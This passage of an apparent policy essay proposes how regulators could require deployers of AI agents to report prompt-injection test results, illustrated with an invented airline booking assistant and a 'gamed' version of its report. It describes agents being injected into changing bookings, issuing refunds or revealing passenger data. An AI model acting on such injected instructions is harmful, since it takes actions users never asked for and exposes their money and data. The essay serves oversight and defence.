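Someone also has to define the figures. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. If CAISI published a standard method for measuring security, each regulator would not have to invent its own.

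### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2025), a paper from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, proposed that developers test each model's dangerous abilities without safeguards, then test whether the safeguards work. It illustrated the idea with four models that are now old. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into requests that a weapon-maker might send, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with under 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have made these two models look equally dangerous.

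Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with under 15% of requests, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly. Compliance rates alone would have made the two models look alike, although an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would have gained more. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they had to use questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They recommend giving government testers that access.

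The same pair of figures is useful for prompt injection because it shows how much depends on the safeguards staying on. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's browser tests, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. If the safeguards failed 1% of the time, the average rate would be (0.99 × 0.5%) + (0.01 × 31.5%), or about 0.8%, which is about 60% higher than if they never failed.

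Deployers can object that the figure without safeguards describes a product nobody uses, and that it will end up in headlines, as the 31.5% did. They also can't switch off protections that the developer trained into the model. A rule could address most of these objections by putting the figure with safeguards first and requiring the figure without them only for safeguards that the deployer controls.

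### Who runs the tests

A company that tests itself can choose a weak attacker, and that choice can greatly change the result. In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, reported tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best of the new attacks that its British counterpart helped develop succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent.

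Many groups want outside testing but disagree about who should do it. In a September letter to the Senate, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including FAR.AI and Consumer Reports asked for mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement on Capitol Releases. But verifiers may compete for customers by being lenient, and the same risk exists when a vendor picks its own auditor for a certificate.

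The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Both points count against having the government test every deployer, because there are thousands.

Deployers could instead test their own systems, and a public body could check a few deployers at random each quarter. It would first repeat the deployer's own test. A much worse result than the deployer had reported would mean that the report was probably false or the system had changed. It would then try attacks that the deployer had never seen. If these succeeded much more often, that would suggest the deployer's test had been too easy. The public body would have to keep its attacks secret and replace any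 that leaked, and it would need test accounts to avoid interfering with real customers.

The tests also have to change as attackers change their methods. Deployers would still be able to compare results with last year's if they ran the old test alongside the new one. This roughly doubles the testing, although replaying recorded attacks takes little effort.

### Lighter duties for small deployers

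FRONTIER's duties depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The harm a deployer can do depends more on what its system is allowed to do, so that would be a better basis for the duties. A five-person travel agency whose assistant can issue refunds may need more scrutiny than a supermarket chain whose chatbot only gives opening hours. Under this approach, some companies would avoid the full duties by giving their agents fewer permissions, which would also make customers safer.

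Small deployers also have too few sessions to rule out low failure rates. An agency with 3,000 sessions a quarter could read every one, find no failures and still have a true failure rate of 0.1%. Its software supplier could pool data from hundreds of such customers and publish one report. Each agency would then report only its incidents and any changes it had made to the standard setup. However, an agency that connects the assistant to its payment system is no longer using the product described in the pooled report.

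### A specimen report

Tern Air is an invented airline with an assistant that books flights. Its report for one quarter might fit on a page.

| Item | Tern Air booking assistant, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 4.2 all quarter, on a rented model whose version has not changed since June 20. Searches flights, changes bookings and refunds up to $500. Reads passengers' emails and partner hotels' web pages. |
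| Attack test | A hired outside team made 25 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and could adapt to the assistant's replies. An attack succeeded if it changed a booking, obtained a refund or revealed another passenger's data. |
| Result with injection filter on | 18 of 1,000 attempts (1.8%); 6 of 40 scenarios (15%, 95% interval 6% to 30%) |
| Result with injection filter off | 212 of 1,000 attempts (21.2%); 29 of 40 scenarios (72.5%, 95% interval 56% to 85%) |
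| Last quarter's attacks, replayed | 31 of 1,000 succeeded against version 4.1 and 9 of 1,000 against version 4.2 |
| Live failures | 0.075% of sessions included an action the passenger had not asked for (95% interval 0.06% to 0.09%). A detector screened a random 200,000 of 2.4 million sessions and flagged 300, of which staff confirmed 120. It caught 160 of 200 planted failures (80%). |
| Severe incidents (money or personal data lost) | 2. A passenger found one and a bank found the other. |
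| Moderate incidents (booking wrongly changed) | 11. The live sample turned up 6, passengers reported 3 and staff noticed 2. |
| Time to contain the severe incidents | 9 days and 31 hours from the first harm; 4 hours and 2 hours from discovery |
| Not measured | Telephone bookings; languages other than English and Spanish; attacks spread over several sessions |

Dividing the 120 confirmed failures by the detector's 80% sensitivity gives a live rate of 150 failures in 200,000 sessions. The interval accounts for chance variation in both the failure count and the sensitivity, but it can't account for real failures being harder to detect than planted ones.

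The items are more useful together than separately. A regulator who saw only Tern Air's incident count would know of 11 wrongly changed bookings, but six of those came from a sample of one session in 12. After correcting for the sampling and the detector's misses, the total for the quarter was probably about 6 / 0.8 × 12 = 90, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 200. Most passengers with a wrong booking evidently never told the airline, or its staff didn't record the complaint.

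Attackers' success rate fell from 3.1% last quarter to 1.8%, which could mean a better product or a weaker team of testers. The product has probably improved, because last quarter's attacks succeeded 9 times when replayed against the new version, down from 31. That drop exaggerates the improvement, however, because recorded attacks can't adapt to the new version's replies.

Reading the 300 flagged sessions at five minutes each would take 25 hours. Hiring the outside attack team and building 200 realistic failures would each cost much more than that labor, though the airline could reuse many of the failures. The total expense is modest for a company with 2.4 million sessions a quarter but would be out of proportion for the travel agency.

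### The same quarter, gamed

Tern Air could also describe that quarter without a single false number.

| Item | Gamed entry | How the airline arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | "Latest version" | It left out the version number and permissions |
| Attack success rate | "0.2% of 5,000 attempts" | It used a public list of old attacks, 10 of which worked |
| Change since last quarter | "Successful attacks down 71%" | It quoted only the replayed attacks |
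| Live failures | "0.006%" | It divided the 120 confirmed failures by 2 million messages instead of 200,000 sessions, and ignored the ones its detector missed |
| Severe incidents | "Our monitoring detected none" | A passenger and a bank had found both |
| Time to contain | "Three hours on average" | It started the clock at discovery |
| Not measured | Blank | The form didn't require an answer |

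The honest live rate is 12.5 times the gamed one, yet an auditor who checked these entries against the airline's records would find that they all matched. The FTC might still call the page misleading as a whole, but it would have to argue about how a reasonable passenger would read it. A regulator can prevent most of these tricks more easily by writing the definitions into the form. The form would set sessions as the denominator, start the clock at the first harm, and require deployers to state who found each incident and fill in the last row.

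A definition that rules out a weak attacker is much harder to write. "A hired outside team" could be four experts or four students. Regulators could use the form to ask deployers how often the same team breaks a deliberately weakened version of the assistant, and the public body's unseen attacks would reveal some of the weak attackers that this question misses.

### Where a pass/fail minimum should remain

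Some protections are better as pass/fail conditions. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. For Tern Air, this could mean that ordinary software outside the model enforces the $500 refund limit, that the assistant can open only the logged-in passenger's records, and that staff can switch the assistant off at any hour. An inspector can check all three, and there is little reason to excuse an airline from any of them because its assistant has a lower attack success rate.

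A regulator could also set a maximum failure rate and apply it to the upper end of the confidence interval. If the limit were 5% of scenarios, a company that tested 40 scenarios with no failures would not pass, because by the rule of three its true failure rate could be as high as 7.5%. It would need to test about 60 without a failure. This would give companies a reason to test more, whereas a limit on the measured rate would reward those that tested only a few scenarios and got lucky.

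Tern Air's upper limit is 30%, so it would fail. Instead of banning the assistant, the regulator could require passengers to confirm each refund or change on a separate screen that the model doesn't control, until a later test gave a better result. Companies would still tend to aim just below any limit, as the ambulance services did with theirs, which is a good reason to publish the rate as well as the verdict.

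### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Publishing the success rate itself would give attackers little help. The row for what was not measured would help them more, because it shows that nobody has tested the telephone line. The figure measured without the filter also shows them how much they would gain by getting around it.

Companies could put these details in a confidential annex for the regulator, along with the wording of successful attacks and the results for each scenario. They would then state publicly only that the test covered text bookings in English and Spanish. Careful buyers could work out the rest from that, though careful attackers could too. Companies could also delay publishing an incident until they had fixed the vulnerability, up to a set limit such as 90 days.

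Keeping the whole report confidential would go too far, because regulators could act on it but buyers would still see only the claim that a system is "secure". Outsiders found the errors in hospital waiting times and the missing miles in driverless-car data only because some of the information was public.

### Penalties and candour

If a regulator fines companies for bad results, the easiest way to avoid a fine is to test less thoroughly. But if the regulator never acts on bad results, a company can keep harming customers as long as it publishes the figures. The best compromise is probably to fine companies for false or missing reports and respond to bad results with restrictions, such as the separate confirmation screen. The regulator would fine a company for bad results only if it knew about a serious weakness and left it in place.

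The fine for not filing has to be larger than the cost of an embarrassing report. A $50,000 fine for publishing nothing won't persuade an airline to publish a bad rate if it expects to lose $2 million in bookings by doing so. The same reasoning applies to single items in a report, so a form could treat a missing figure as a failed test.

Candid companies would still get bad press, though less of it once their competitors had to publish the same figures. They would also worry about lawsuits, since a published list of incidents would help anyone who wanted to sue. American aviation has a partial solution: federal law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, but they can still use the facts its investigators collected. Under a similar rule for AI, Tern Air could admit that it took nine days to contain a leak without the admission becoming evidence,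 and passengers who sued could still use the airline's own records.
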